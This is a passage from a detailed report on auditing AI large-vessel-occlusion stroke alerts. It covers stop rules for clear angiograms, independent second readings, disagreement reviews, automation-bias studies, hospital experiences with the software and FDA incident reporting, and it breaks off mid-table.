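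### A sample rule for a clear angiogram

The following rule is an illustration, not a published or tested protocol. It applies only when an AI alert has reported an LVO and the first angiogram shows that the artery is open.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The artery named in the alert fills normally on the first angiogram. |
| Point | Before any wire, microcatheter or device crosses the suspected site. |
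| Default action | Nothing crosses. The operator takes a second view and injects any other artery that could explain the symptoms. A colleague opens the full CTA. If no treatable blockage appears, the operator ends the procedure. |
| Who may call it | Anyone in the room, with the words "open artery, hold." A named person who is not assisting the operator watches for the trigger and keeps time. |
| Who may override it | The operator, after pointing out a blockage on a specific image and hearing a second physician agree, in person or by phone. If no second physician answers within three minutes, the operator may treat a visible blockage that fits the symptoms. |
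| Record | The time of the trigger, the images reviewed, the decision, the reason and the names of those who agreed or objected. |

The three-minute limit is a judgment call, meant to keep an unanswered phone from delaying treatment for a patient whose clot has been found in another artery. Even after the three minutes are up, the rule doesn't allow a device in an artery where nobody can see a blockage. Before adopting the rule, the hospital should time the pause in a few simulated cases and change the limit if staff can't open a CTA that quickly.

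## Who should review the disagreement independently, and how?

Under the sample stop rule, the operator needs a second physician's agreement to override the rule. That agreement means little if the second physician has already accepted the alert or helped decide to treat the patient. The second physician has only minutes to review the case, but can spare the patient an unnecessary device. A hospital also needs someone to review the case afterward, as part of quality assurance, to establish why the alert and the angiogram disagreed. This reviewer can take days, and can correct the patient's record or find a fault in the software.

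Both reviews work best when the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first reader's. If two physicians each miss 10% of clots on CTA and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%. If the second physician repeats half of the first one's misses, they will miss 5%.

### What makes a review independent

The reviewer should have had no part in the first decision, since people find it hard to judge their own work afresh. They should read the original images, not a compressed preview or a marked screenshot, and record their findings before they see the AI output.

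*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes how a British company that reads scans remotely checked a program for detecting bleeding in the brain. Thirty radiologists opened the original scan before looking at the original report and the image the software had marked. None audited their own reports. Writing down the first reading would strengthen this process, because it would show whether an auditor changed their mind after seeing the AI image.

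At one hospital trust in the UK's National Health Service, two lead radiologists reviewed findings that software had flagged but the original reports had left out. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* reports that neither knew who the patient or the original radiologist was, which made it harder to defer to a respected colleague. But they could probably tell what the software had reported, since they received only AI-flagged findings. They confirmed 11.5% of the suspected lung clots.

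The reviewer can still know about the patient's condition. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, two specialists in Salzburg who checked lung scans had earlier images and the original scan requests. A stroke reviewer should likewise know which side of the body is weak, so they can examine the relevant arteries closely.

### A second reading during the procedure

The hospital should choose in advance a reviewer who does not receive the AI alerts, such as a specialist at a partner hospital, and check that this person can open a full CTA within a minute or two. An on-call neuroradiologist, another neurointerventionalist or a radiologist working remotely would be a natural choice, but many of them will already have seen the alert.

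The caller should describe the symptoms and ask whether the large arteries are open, without mentioning the alert or the angiogram. A team member writes down the answer and the time. The caller then reveals the alert, and the reviewer looks at the angiogram. The reviewer should answer separately whether the artery was blocked at the time of the CTA and whether it is blocked now. This sequence is an inference from the audits. The stop rule, not the reviewer, determines who may halt the procedure.

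A reviewing physician called during a procedure will guess that something has gone wrong. To avoid this hint, the hospital could request a second reading after every alert, while staff are preparing the patient. That would also catch some false alarms before the puncture, but it would give the reviewer more work.

Running the software again is no substitute for an independent review. In *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software*, Mellander, Hillal and colleagues (2023) reran the program on 60 scans in Lund, Sweden, and all 60 results were the same as before.

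### The case for showing the reviewer the AI output

Radiologists may read a scan more accurately with AI than without it. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study of lung scans at three centers, radiologists made 7 errors with the software and 29 without it, while the software alone made 43. Hiding the AI output from the reviewer could therefore remove useful help.

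The output can also help a reviewer work out why an alert was wrong. CINA puts a square around each suspected blockage, so the reviewer knows where to look. Mellander and colleagues found a likely cause for 4 of CINA's 13 false alarms, an aneurysm in two and the shape of the artery in the other two.

A reviewer who sees the software's square first can't provide independent evidence about whether the software was right. Having the reviewer record a reading before seeing the AI output preserves that evidence and still gives them the software's help. If the reviewer then changes their answer, the record should include both answers and the reason for the change.

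### How hospitals review disagreements about scans

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a system for catching findings that a radiologist may have missed on CT scans for bleeding in the brain, neck fractures and lung clots. A text-interpretation program compared each radiologist's report with the AI output. The system emailed the quality team if the AI result was strongly positive, the report was negative and the radiologist had never opened the AI output.

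Over two and a half years, the hospitals ran 111,674 scans through the AI, which prioritized 12,412 as positive. Only 46 met all the conditions for review, and 26 of those contained a finding the radiologist had missed. In 85% of cases, staff corrected the report and documented that they had passed on the result within 24 hours of the original report.

The system did not look for findings that the radiologist had seen and wrongly rejected, or for anything the AI had missed, so the 26 cases are a minimum. Team member M. Chekmeyan told Health Imaging that hospitals need to build this kind of monitoring into the workflow once they start using AI (*Natural language processing can limit report discrepancies between AI and radiologists*).

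Northwell Health, a large hospital network in New York, reviewed disagreements whether the AI or the radiologist had reported the finding. Carey describes the process for lung clots in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. Radiologists recorded "yes" or "no" in a dedicated field of the report, a text program checked the entry against the rest of the report, and staff resolved any mismatch by hand. If the radiologist and the AI disagreed, an expert decided which was right, and the hospital amended the report where necessary.

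The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 708 of 32,501 scans, or 2.2%. At a conference in December 2024, the researchers reported that the AI had been right in 163 of those cases (23%). The version published in 2026 gives a much lower figure. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the AI was right in 11.3% of the disagreements, or about 80 cases. The experts sided with the radiologist in 86% of cases where only the AI had reported a clot, and in 90% where only the radiologist had. RT, a trade publication for respiratory therapists, reports that the software missed 483 clots that radiologists found.

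Northwell's study of brain aneurysms, published in September 2026, ran the AI in what Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* calls "shadow mode". The software analyzed 3,856 CTAs, but the radiologists did not see its results. Specialist neuroradiologists then reviewed the disagreements. Of the 101 AI findings that were not in the radiologists' reports, the specialists confirmed 55 as aneurysms and rejected 46. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the AI missed. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 84.6% and a positive predictive value of 78.2% for the AI, compared with 71.8% and 92.7% for the radiologists.

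These percentages imply that the AI was right in about 66 of 142 disagreements (46%), far more often than in the lung study. One likely reason is that the radiologists in the lung study could see the AI output and accept correct findings, so the remaining disagreements were mostly over findings they had considered and rejected. The studies also covered different diseases, which may explain part of the gap.

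Two other studies used a much broader definition of disagreement. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an outside radiologist reviewed 5,289 disagreements in less than five hours, or about three seconds each. Many arose only because a report used a general phrase such as "known extensive disease" instead of listing each finding. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared the number, size and location of nodules (small spots in the lung) and found at least one difference in 84% of scans.

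| Study | Scans | Disagreements reviewed | Reports that were wrong or missed something important |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cross-Check QA* | 111,674 | 46 | 26 (57%) |
| Northwell, aneurysms | 3,856 | about 142 | about 66 (46%) |
| Northwell, lung clots | 32,501 | 708 | about 80 (11%) |
| Chest X-ray double reading | 25,104 | 5,289 | 47 (0.9%) |
| Lung nodules | 650 | 546 | 2 (0.4%) |

If reviewers have to dismiss hundreds of trivial differences for each real error, they may start to dismiss the real ones too. A stroke program can avoid this by counting only disagreements about whether a particular artery was blocked.

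Even an expert reading of the scan may not settle a case. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a randomized trial published in 2026, included 26,505 expert reviews of disagreements. Some patients were diagnosed with cancer after a reader had dismissed a positive AI finding, yet the reviewers found only a few definite errors by readers. Reviewers should also check what happened to the patient. For instance, if the angiogram was clear but a later MRI shows fresh damage in the area supplied by the artery named in the alert, that would suggest a clot had been there.

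### What carries over to a procedure

All these studies reviewed scans, which look the same a day later. A patient with a missed lung clot may still benefit from treatment the next day, so a correction within 24 hours is useful. But a thrombectomy is usually over in an hour or two, and during that time the artery can change on its own or because of what the operator does.

A system that compares reports with AI output could also miss the cases this reference covers. If the software raises a false alarm and a hurried radiologist agrees with it, the report and the AI output match, so neither Cross-Check QA nor Northwell's process would flag the case. Only the angiogram contradicts them. For stroke procedures, the angiogram result should therefore trigger the review, whatever the CTA report says.

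Several features of the scan reviews would still work. Reviews can start automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to report a colleague. An expert who did not make the first reading can examine the original CTA and the complete angiogram. Staff can correct the report and tell the treating team. The hospital can also count both false alerts and blockages that the software missed.

### Why reviewing only disagreements hides errors

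A review limited to disagreements will miss any case where the physician and the software make the same mistake. Mellander and colleagues list this as a limitation of their Lund study, which tested CINA on 400 patients, half of whom had undergone thrombectomy. They treated the original radiology report as correct unless the software disagreed with it, and a senior interventional neuroradiologist reread only the disputed scans.

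This method can raise the software's score but never lower it. The second reading could show that the software was right when it disagreed with the report, but nobody checked whether both were wrong when they agreed.

The problem is probably greatest for smaller arteries. CINA found only 4 of the 61 known blockages in M2. If a radiologist had overlooked another one, the software would very likely have missed it too, and the study would have counted the scan as a correct negative. Two physicians, at least one of them a neuroradiologist, originally read each scan, which should have limited such misses. They could also have reported a blockage that wasn't there, since Mellander and colleagues note that severe narrowing can look like a blockage on CTA. A catheter angiogram might have been a more accurate standard, they add, but many patients who have a CTA never have one.

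The Northwell aneurysm results allow a rough estimate of how many cases such a review leaves out. The reported sensitivities fit a total of 195 aneurysms found by the AI, the radiologists or both. The AI found 165 and the radiologists 140. The radiologists missed 55 of the AI's 165, or a third. If they also missed a third of the aneurysms the AI missed, the 30 they found would be two-thirds of 45, and neither would have found the other 15. With those 15 included, the AI's sensitivity would be 79% instead of 85%, and the radiologists' 67% instead of 72%. The real number of shared misses is probably higher, because very small aneurysms are hard for both to detect.

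The bias can also grow over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect lung clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped questioning it. Patient mortality did not change, but mortality is a crude measure of missed clots or needless treatment.

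This made-up example shows what would happen if physicians also became less willing to question negative results. In each period, 100 patients have a blocked artery and the software finds 85 of them.

| Who finds the blockage | Before physicians defer | After physicians defer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 80 |
| Only the physician | 10 | 5 |
| Only the software | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Software's measured sensitivity | 85 of 95 (89%) | 85 of 90 (94%) |

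The software has not improved, and twice as many patients go home or to a ward with an undetected blockage. Yet a review of disagreements would show fewer disputes and make the software look more accurate.

### Check a random sample of agreements

An independent reviewer should also read a random sample of scans on which the physician and the software agreed. In Salzburg, the two specialists reread every eligible scan from two short periods, 46 in the first and 40 in the second. The protocol for a British study, *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, calls for experts to review a subset that includes both positive and negative scans.

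The hospital needs a random sample to estimate an error rate. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* rechecked 11 disputed X-rays, chosen partly because the patients had also had a CT scan. Cases chosen this way can show what kinds of error occur, but not how often.

If a reviewer finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen scans, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Finding no errors in 300 negative scans would therefore suggest a rate below about 1%. That would be reassuring, but it wouldn't rule out a serious problem. The Charlotte network had about 3,500 patients without an alert in one year, and 1% of them would be 35 missed blockages, compared with 220 that physicians knew about.

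The hospital can make better use of the reviewers' time by sampling more heavily from the scans most likely to contain a missed blockage, such as those of patients with severe symptoms. It needs to record what fraction of each group it sampled so that it can weight the results correctly. When the AI and the physician both call a scan positive, many patients will have an angiogram that serves as a check, although a clot may have dissolved by then.

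### What to log and how to classify it

The log should include every alert, even those a physician dismissed within a minute, because otherwise the hospital can't calculate a PPV. It should also include scans that the software failed to analyze. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* found that a program had not analyzed 21% of eligible scans. The program's sensitivity was 66% on the scans it analyzed, but 60% across all eligible scans.

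With basic information about each patient, such as age and sex, the hospital can check whether errors are more common in some groups. *Sociodemographic disparities in diagnostic discordance between radiologists and a commercial AI algorithm* describes how Northwell researchers looked for such differences in the lung-clot data.

After the review, staff can classify each disagreement by its most likely cause. The following categories are illustrative.

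| Cause | Evidence for it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Software error | The artery was open on a good CTA | Add to the error count and send to the manufacturer |
| Faulty input | Movement, poor contrast timing, missing images or the wrong patient | Correct the scanning or data transfer |
| Blockage outside the software's coverage | The blocked artery is not one that the product checks | Remind staff what the product covers |
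| Clot dissolved or moved | The CTA shows a blockage that the angiogram does not | Count the alert as correct |
| Physician's reading error | An independent reader disagrees with the original reading | Correct the report and give feedback |
| Incomplete angiogram | The operator did not inject or adequately show a relevant artery | Review the technique and the patient's care |
| Undetermined | The images do not settle the question | Keep the case in the log under this heading |

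A case can have more than one cause. For example, if a radiologist confirmed the software's false alarm, the log should show both errors. Without the "undetermined" category, staff might list unclear cases as software errors or dissolved clots, which would make the totals look more certain than they are.

### Recording rejected findings

Carey reports in *ECR* that speakers at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026 discussed how to record such disagreements during routine work. Sergey Morozov, a consultant on medical AI, described a pilot project by Peter Mildenberger that would let radiologists reject an AI finding from within the hospital's image archive. Morozov stressed that someone then has to check the rejected findings.

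Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist and AI consultant, argued that trends are more informative than single cases. If a whole department keeps disagreeing with the software, the software probably has a problem, but if only one radiologist does, that radiologist may be at fault. This is a sensible starting point, though the lone radiologist could also be the only one reading carefully. An independent reading of a sample of that person's cases would help determine which explanation is right.

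Harvey informally estimated the discrepancy rate in radiology at up to 5% to 10% and said that most users never report the discrepancies they find. He wants manufacturers to accept reports directly from the software radiologists already use, because busy people will not search documentation for an email address. Some in the audience worried that a hospital could use a recorded disagreement against the radiologist, which might also discourage reporting.

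In the angiography suite, the equivalent of a "reject" button would be a short entry that staff complete after every procedure that followed an alert. A button attached to the alert would not be enough, because the software issues no alert when it misses a blockage.

### When to report and when to suspend the software

The manufacturer needs the software version, its output, the independent reviewer's findings and, where privacy rules allow, a copy of the scan without the patient's name. It may notice a pattern across hospitals that no single hospital would.

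Some events also require a formal report. US hospitals have 10 working days to notify both the FDA and the manufacturer of a death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. They must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. A false alarm that a physician dismisses at once would not normally qualify, but one that led to a torn artery might. Hospitals can report other malfunctions to the FDA voluntarily.

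Morozov recommended a governance committee with the power to take a tool out of use. Some faults justify suspending the tool immediately, such as attaching results to the wrong patient or repeatedly marking the wrong side of the brain. A gradual rise in false alarms is harder to judge, because the monthly count varies by chance.

Suppose a hospital gets 20 alerts a month and expects 40% of them, or 8, to be false. Thirteen or more false alarms would occur by chance in only about 2% of months. Over a year, though, the chance of at least one such month is about 22%, so the hospital shouldn't suspend the software automatically when it happens. A limit of 13 can also miss a real problem, because if the true share of false alarms rose to 60%, the count would reach 13 in only about 42% of months. It makes more sense for a high count to prompt a case review and for the committee to look at several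 months together.

If the committee suspends the software, staff have to tell everyone who normally receives alerts, or some may assume that a scan is clear because no alert arrived. Radiologists and the stroke team continue to read every CTA, as they should even when the software is running. Before restoring the alerts, the hospital can test the corrected software on the cases that caused trouble and then run it in shadow mode, as Northwell did, until it has analyzed enough new scans to show whether the problem is fixed.

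## How do physicians respond when they and the AI disagree?

Stop rules and second readings work only if physicians are willing to contradict the software. In experiments, many physicians accept wrong AI findings that they reject when they read the same scan alone, and the least experienced tend to do this most often. Physicians also ignore correct advice. At least two hospitals have stopped using stroke software that their radiologists did not value.

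No published study appears to have observed operators when an angiogram contradicted an AI alert. The nearest evidence comes from radiologists reading stored images, physicians making decisions about hypothetical patients, and hospitals that tracked how staff used stroke software. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes the same gap in ultrasound, where nobody has tested how sonographers respond to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan.

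### False findings on brain scans

The experiment closest to stroke care concerns aneurysms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to read 20 MR angiograms, which show the brain's arteries without X-rays. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one normal feature as an aneurysm, such as a looping artery, a tiny branch or a funnel-shaped widening where a branch begins. On the other ten, it had marked only real aneurysms.

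Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. They did not know what the study was testing. To build trust, the researchers first showed them five examples in which the software was right. They also told the radiologists to look at the software's marks before the original images. The radiologists rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). For each aneurysm they reported, they recommended an MRI, a catheter angiogram or no follow-up.

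The table lists results without AI first, then with AI. Each group had three readers and so gave 30 ratings of false findings.

| | Residents | General radiologists | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding rated "certainly no aneurysm" | 19, then 7 | 18, then 14 | 19, then 19 |
| MRI recommended for a false finding | 9, then 21 | 7, then 9 | 8, then 6 |
| Catheter angiogram recommended for a false finding | 1, then 1 | 4, then 3 | 3, then 3 |
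| Real aneurysms found | 69%, then 100% | 97%, then 97% | 94%, then 97% |
| Specificity per patient | 81%, then 66% | 70%, then 79% | 88%, then 94% |
| Mean reading time | 228 s, then 164 s | 157 s, then 126 s | 154 s, then 118 s |

When they read alone, the residents, who had a year or less of experience in neuroradiology, were confident that 19 of the 30 false findings were harmless, but that fell to 7 when they saw the software's mark. The change among general radiologists could have been due to chance, and the neuroradiologists did not change overall. But each group had only three people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on specialists.

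The residents also benefited most from the software. Without it they missed nearly a third of the aneurysms, and with it they missed none. Residents told to ignore the software would therefore avoid its false findings but miss many real aneurysms.

The false findings led residents to recommend more MRI scans but hardly affected recommendations for catheter angiograms. All nine readers together recommended 8 angiograms without AI and 7 with it. Physicians may want stronger evidence before they recommend an invasive test. But these patients had time for another scan, and physicians may not show the same restraint in an emergency such as a suspected stroke, when the patient can't wait.

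Two readers said they would feel compelled to follow up a positive AI result for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that AI findings unsettle referring physicians, so a radiologist who disagrees has to explain why. When staff follow a wrong alert, a hospital therefore can't assume that they trusted it.

Reading with AI took about a quarter less time on average, even though half the scans contained a false finding. This may not hold for other products. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) found that AI lengthened reading times for both junior and senior radiologists and did not significantly improve their sensitivity.

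Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Few of the readers in their study worried about misses, and many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little. The FDA's 2022 letter on LVO software warned about the same assumption, that a scan without an alert is normal.

### Wrong advice can sway experts too

An earlier mammography experiment found a much larger effect on specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. They made the first 10 correct to establish trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

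| Reader's experience | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so the drop reflects both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. Kim and colleagues compared AI with no AI, which isolates the harm better. The tasks also differed. Choosing a category on a scale is a judgment that readers have no obvious way to check, whereas they can look at a marked artery and see whether it bulges. If that explains why the specialists did better on aneurysms, an operator should find it easier to reject a false alert when the angiogram plainly shows the artery filling than when the images are ambiguous.

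A physician who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* accounted for this by running the AI in every consultation but showing its suggestions to only some of the physicians. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) where they could not.

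If physicians who saw the AI's wrong suggestion had made the same error as often as those who didn't, about 21 of their 51 diagnoses would still have matched it. Seeing the suggestion may have caused about 8 more matches, but the difference between the groups could also have been due to chance. A hospital reviewing a needless angiogram faces the same problem. A badly narrowed artery can look blocked to both the software and a careful physician, so their agreement on a false alarm doesn't prove that the alert swayed the physician.

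### When patients' results contradict the AI

In the aneurysm and mammography experiments, the evidence against the AI was in the image the physician was reading. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, instead tested whether physicians learn from outcomes that contradict the AI. They recruited physicians online and asked them to treat 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly labeled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

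The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterward, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally for both groups | Drug works for neither group |
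|---|---|---|
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Mean rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Mean rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47 |

In the first experiment, many patients did not get an effective drug because of the false label. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" group would recover, compared with 48% of the "low sensitivity" group. In the second, the physicians believed the label and also thought a useless drug had a substantial effect.

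Vinas and colleagues suggest that the physicians' choices shaped the evidence they saw. A physician who gives the drug to most "high sensitivity" patients sees many recoveries with the drug and few without it, so the drug appears to work. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability predicted how they used the drug. So a hospital can't assume that staff who call themselves skeptical of AI will resist a wrong alert.

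The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians had no relevant medical knowledge to use, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it could have been reasonable at first. The experiments also had no comparison group that saw the same labels attributed to another source. The team's earlier study of the general public found a similar effect without presenting the labels as AI-based, so labels may mislead people whatever their source.

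The physicians in these experiments had to notice a pattern across 60 uncertain outcomes. An operator looking at an angiogram has an easier task, because one clear picture shows whether the artery is open. The results are therefore more relevant to a stroke team judging over several months whether its software is reliable. The team will remember the alerts that led to a successful thrombectomy, but may never compare them with the false alarms that someone dismissed in a minute.

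### Ignoring advice that is correct

Physicians also reject correct AI suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examiners looking for disease in Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The examiners gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis. They changed a wrong answer to a right one after a correct suggestion in only 8% of cases.

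Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after a correct suggestion. Experts were more likely to abandon a correct answer after the AI had supported it, which is hard to explain as confidence in their own judgment. The study lists algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, as a probable factor. Experience may therefore protect physicians from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice.

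### Changing what the physician sees

The readers in the aneurysm study saw the AI output first and tended to trust it too much, while the endoscopy examiners committed to an answer first and often ignored good advice. The order may explain this difference, but the two studies also differed in their tasks, software and readers, and neither tested both orders on the same images. Recording a reading before looking at the AI output preserves an independent opinion, but these studies can't show how many errors it would prevent.

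Bernstein and colleagues varied the display in a 2023 pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays. In a trade commentary on the results, medical imaging professional Mark Watts reports that some radiologists expected the AI's findings to stay in the patient's record permanently, while others expected the hospital to delete any finding they rejected. Those who expected deletion were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Watts attributes this to discomfort with leaving a visible disagreement on file, which fits the legal worries Kim and colleagues heard from their readers.

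Watts reports that drawing a box around the suspicious area also helped, even when the AI was wrong. He suggests that a radiologist can check a boxed spot and reject it, but is left in doubt by a vague warning about a whole region. Stroke software could similarly mark the exact point where the contrast appears to stop. The study was small and used a different kind of image, so the idea needs testing on CTAs before a hospital relies on it.

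Watts concludes that hospitals should delete rejected findings. Hospitals then couldn't count false alarms or find out later whether the AI or the radiologist was right. A hospital could instead keep rejected findings in a quality log separate from the patient's record. It is unclear whether radiologists would feel as free to disagree if they knew about the log.

Another option is to warn physicians that the AI can be wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students classified made-up tissue samples with help from an AI. One group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. The study concludes that warning people about errors makes them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Warnings may work less well on physicians. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in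 Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

### How hospitals have received stroke software

Physicians form an opinion of software as they use it repeatedly. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that ran LVO software in its emergency department for most of September 2021. The software analyzed CTAs from 48 patients, 2 of whom had an LVO. It found both but also raised about four false alarms, a specificity of 92%. Two-thirds of its alerts were therefore wrong, while the manufacturer's figures had implied that only 2% to 5% would be. The radiologists came to see the software as inaccurate, and the hospital removed it.

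Scaringi and colleagues attribute the removal to a cognitive bias called the accuracy paradox, in which people judge an accurate test to be inaccurate because the condition is rare. That seems a little unfair to the radiologists, who were right that most alerts were false. The advice that follows is still sound: before the software goes live, staff should know what share of alerts will probably be wrong at their own hospital. The software found both LVOs, but two cases are far too few to confirm its sensitivity, because that result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 16% to 100%.

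Disappointed expectations are a more likely explanation for this case than exhaustion. People sometimes call cases like this alarm fatigue, a weakening response to alarms after many false ones, but there were only four false alarms in 27 days, or about one a week.

The most detailed account of how users felt is *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* (van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues, 2023), which followed a Dutch university hospital's use of Nicolab's StrokeViewer throughout 2021. The program emailed radiologists and residents when a result was ready, and they had to log in through a web browser to see it. Phone alerts became available halfway through the year, but the hospital did not use them.

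Across 491 scans, the software correctly located 56 of 81 blockages (69%) and raised 36 false alarms. It found 31 of 34 blockages in M1 but only 19 of 38 in M2. Some users may have expected it to find blockages at the back of the brain, which it was not designed to do. Counting those as misses would have lowered its apparent sensitivity to 51%.

About 40 physicians had access at any one time. Van Leeuwen and colleagues surveyed them in February, June and December:

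| Question | February | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in diagnosing a blockage (1 to 10) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Ease of use (1 to 10) | 8.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| How much they would miss the software (1 to 10) | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Net promoter score (−100 to 100) | −64 | −70 | −56 |

The net promoter score is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend the software minus the percentage who would not recommend it. By December, 8 of 17 respondents said they rarely or never used the software to diagnose LVO, and log-ins had declined over the year. Even so, 7 of the 17 wanted to keep it, 5 did not, 3 were neutral, and 2 would keep it only for other purposes.

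The department stopped using the software for LVO detection, citing its limited sensitivity, fluctuating use and cost, as well as the survey results. Missed blockages mattered more than false alarms in that decision. Radiologists may have used the software less because opening a separate website during an emergency is a nuisance, so the falling use doesn't show that they had learned to distrust the results. The study also didn't measure whether the software changed their readings. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists saw no value in a lung-nodule program that had improved their performance.

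### Does a more engaged team work faster?

Ebirim, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms*, measured how much stroke teams used the software's messaging functions by counting active users and comments per patient for each center and week. They analyzed 101 thrombectomy patients from a randomized trial at four US stroke centers, probably the same trial that found an 11.2-minute reduction in time to puncture.

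Each additional comment per patient was associated with a 2.6-minute shorter time from arrival to arterial puncture (confidence interval 0.1 to 5.1 minutes). The number of users made no clear difference. Giving more people the app may therefore achieve little unless they use it to talk to each other.

The comments may not have caused the time saving, since a well-organized team would probably both communicate more and work faster. With only four centers, one unusual hospital could strongly affect the result. The busiest center had a median of 5.8 comments per patient. The study did not report the content of the comments, so we can't tell whether anyone used them to question an alert. "M1 looks open to me" would count the same as a message that the suite was ready.

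### Why specialists accepted fewer patients at hospitals with AI

A much larger comparison used the records of a US company whose neurologists assess stroke patients by video. It covered 14,116 consultations at 166 hospitals, 76 of which used Viz, between December 2021 and March 2022. When a neurologist suspected an LVO, they contacted a neurointerventionalist, who decided whether to accept the patient for thrombectomy. The median time from arrival to that contact was 39.5 minutes shorter at hospitals with AI, but neurointerventionalists accepted a smaller share of the patients referred from those hospitals.

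| | Hospitals with AI | Hospitals without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke consultations | 8,557 | 5,559 |
| Suspected LVOs | 459 (5.4%) | 230 (4.1%) |
| Accepted for thrombectomy | 195 | 115 |
| Accepted, as a share of suspected LVOs | 42% | 50% |
| Accepted, as a share of all consultations | 2.3% | 2.1% |

The researchers suggest that the app let specialists examine the full scan on a phone and turn down patients who would not have benefited from a transfer. If so, the lower acceptance rate is a benefit, because it spared patients unnecessary travel and procedures. Specialists accepted a smaller share of suspected LVOs with AI than without it, both from hospitals that could not perform thrombectomy (36% vs. 47%) and from those that could (51% vs. 66%), though the second difference could have been due to chance.

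Another possible explanation is that the alerts prompted neurologists to ask about more doubtful cases, which the specialists then declined. Hospitals with AI referred more suspected LVOs, but specialists accepted almost the same share of all patients. The study did not record which patients had an alert, whether the alert was correct or why the specialist declined, so it can't show whether the alerts improved patient selection or added false alarms.

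The hospitals also differed in other ways. All the comprehensive stroke centers, which handle the most complex cases, were in the AI group and accounted for a fifth of its patients. Hospitals with AI received more advance warnings from ambulances and performed CTA more often. The study reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference in acceptance, but a standard test on the published counts gives about 0.06 overall and about 0.02 for hospitals that could not perform thrombectomy. The lead researcher had a financial stake in Viz.ai, and several others worked for the telemedicine company.

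### What reports to the FDA can and can't show

A single hospital rarely sees enough cases to detect uncommon harms. The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Researchers searched it for devices that use machine learning, the technique behind most current medical AI, and found 266 reports about 25 devices, submitted between January 2015 and October 2021. They classified each report by its main cause.

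| Main cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data the device failed to capture or captured badly | 218 (82%) | A scanner stopped partway through a scan |
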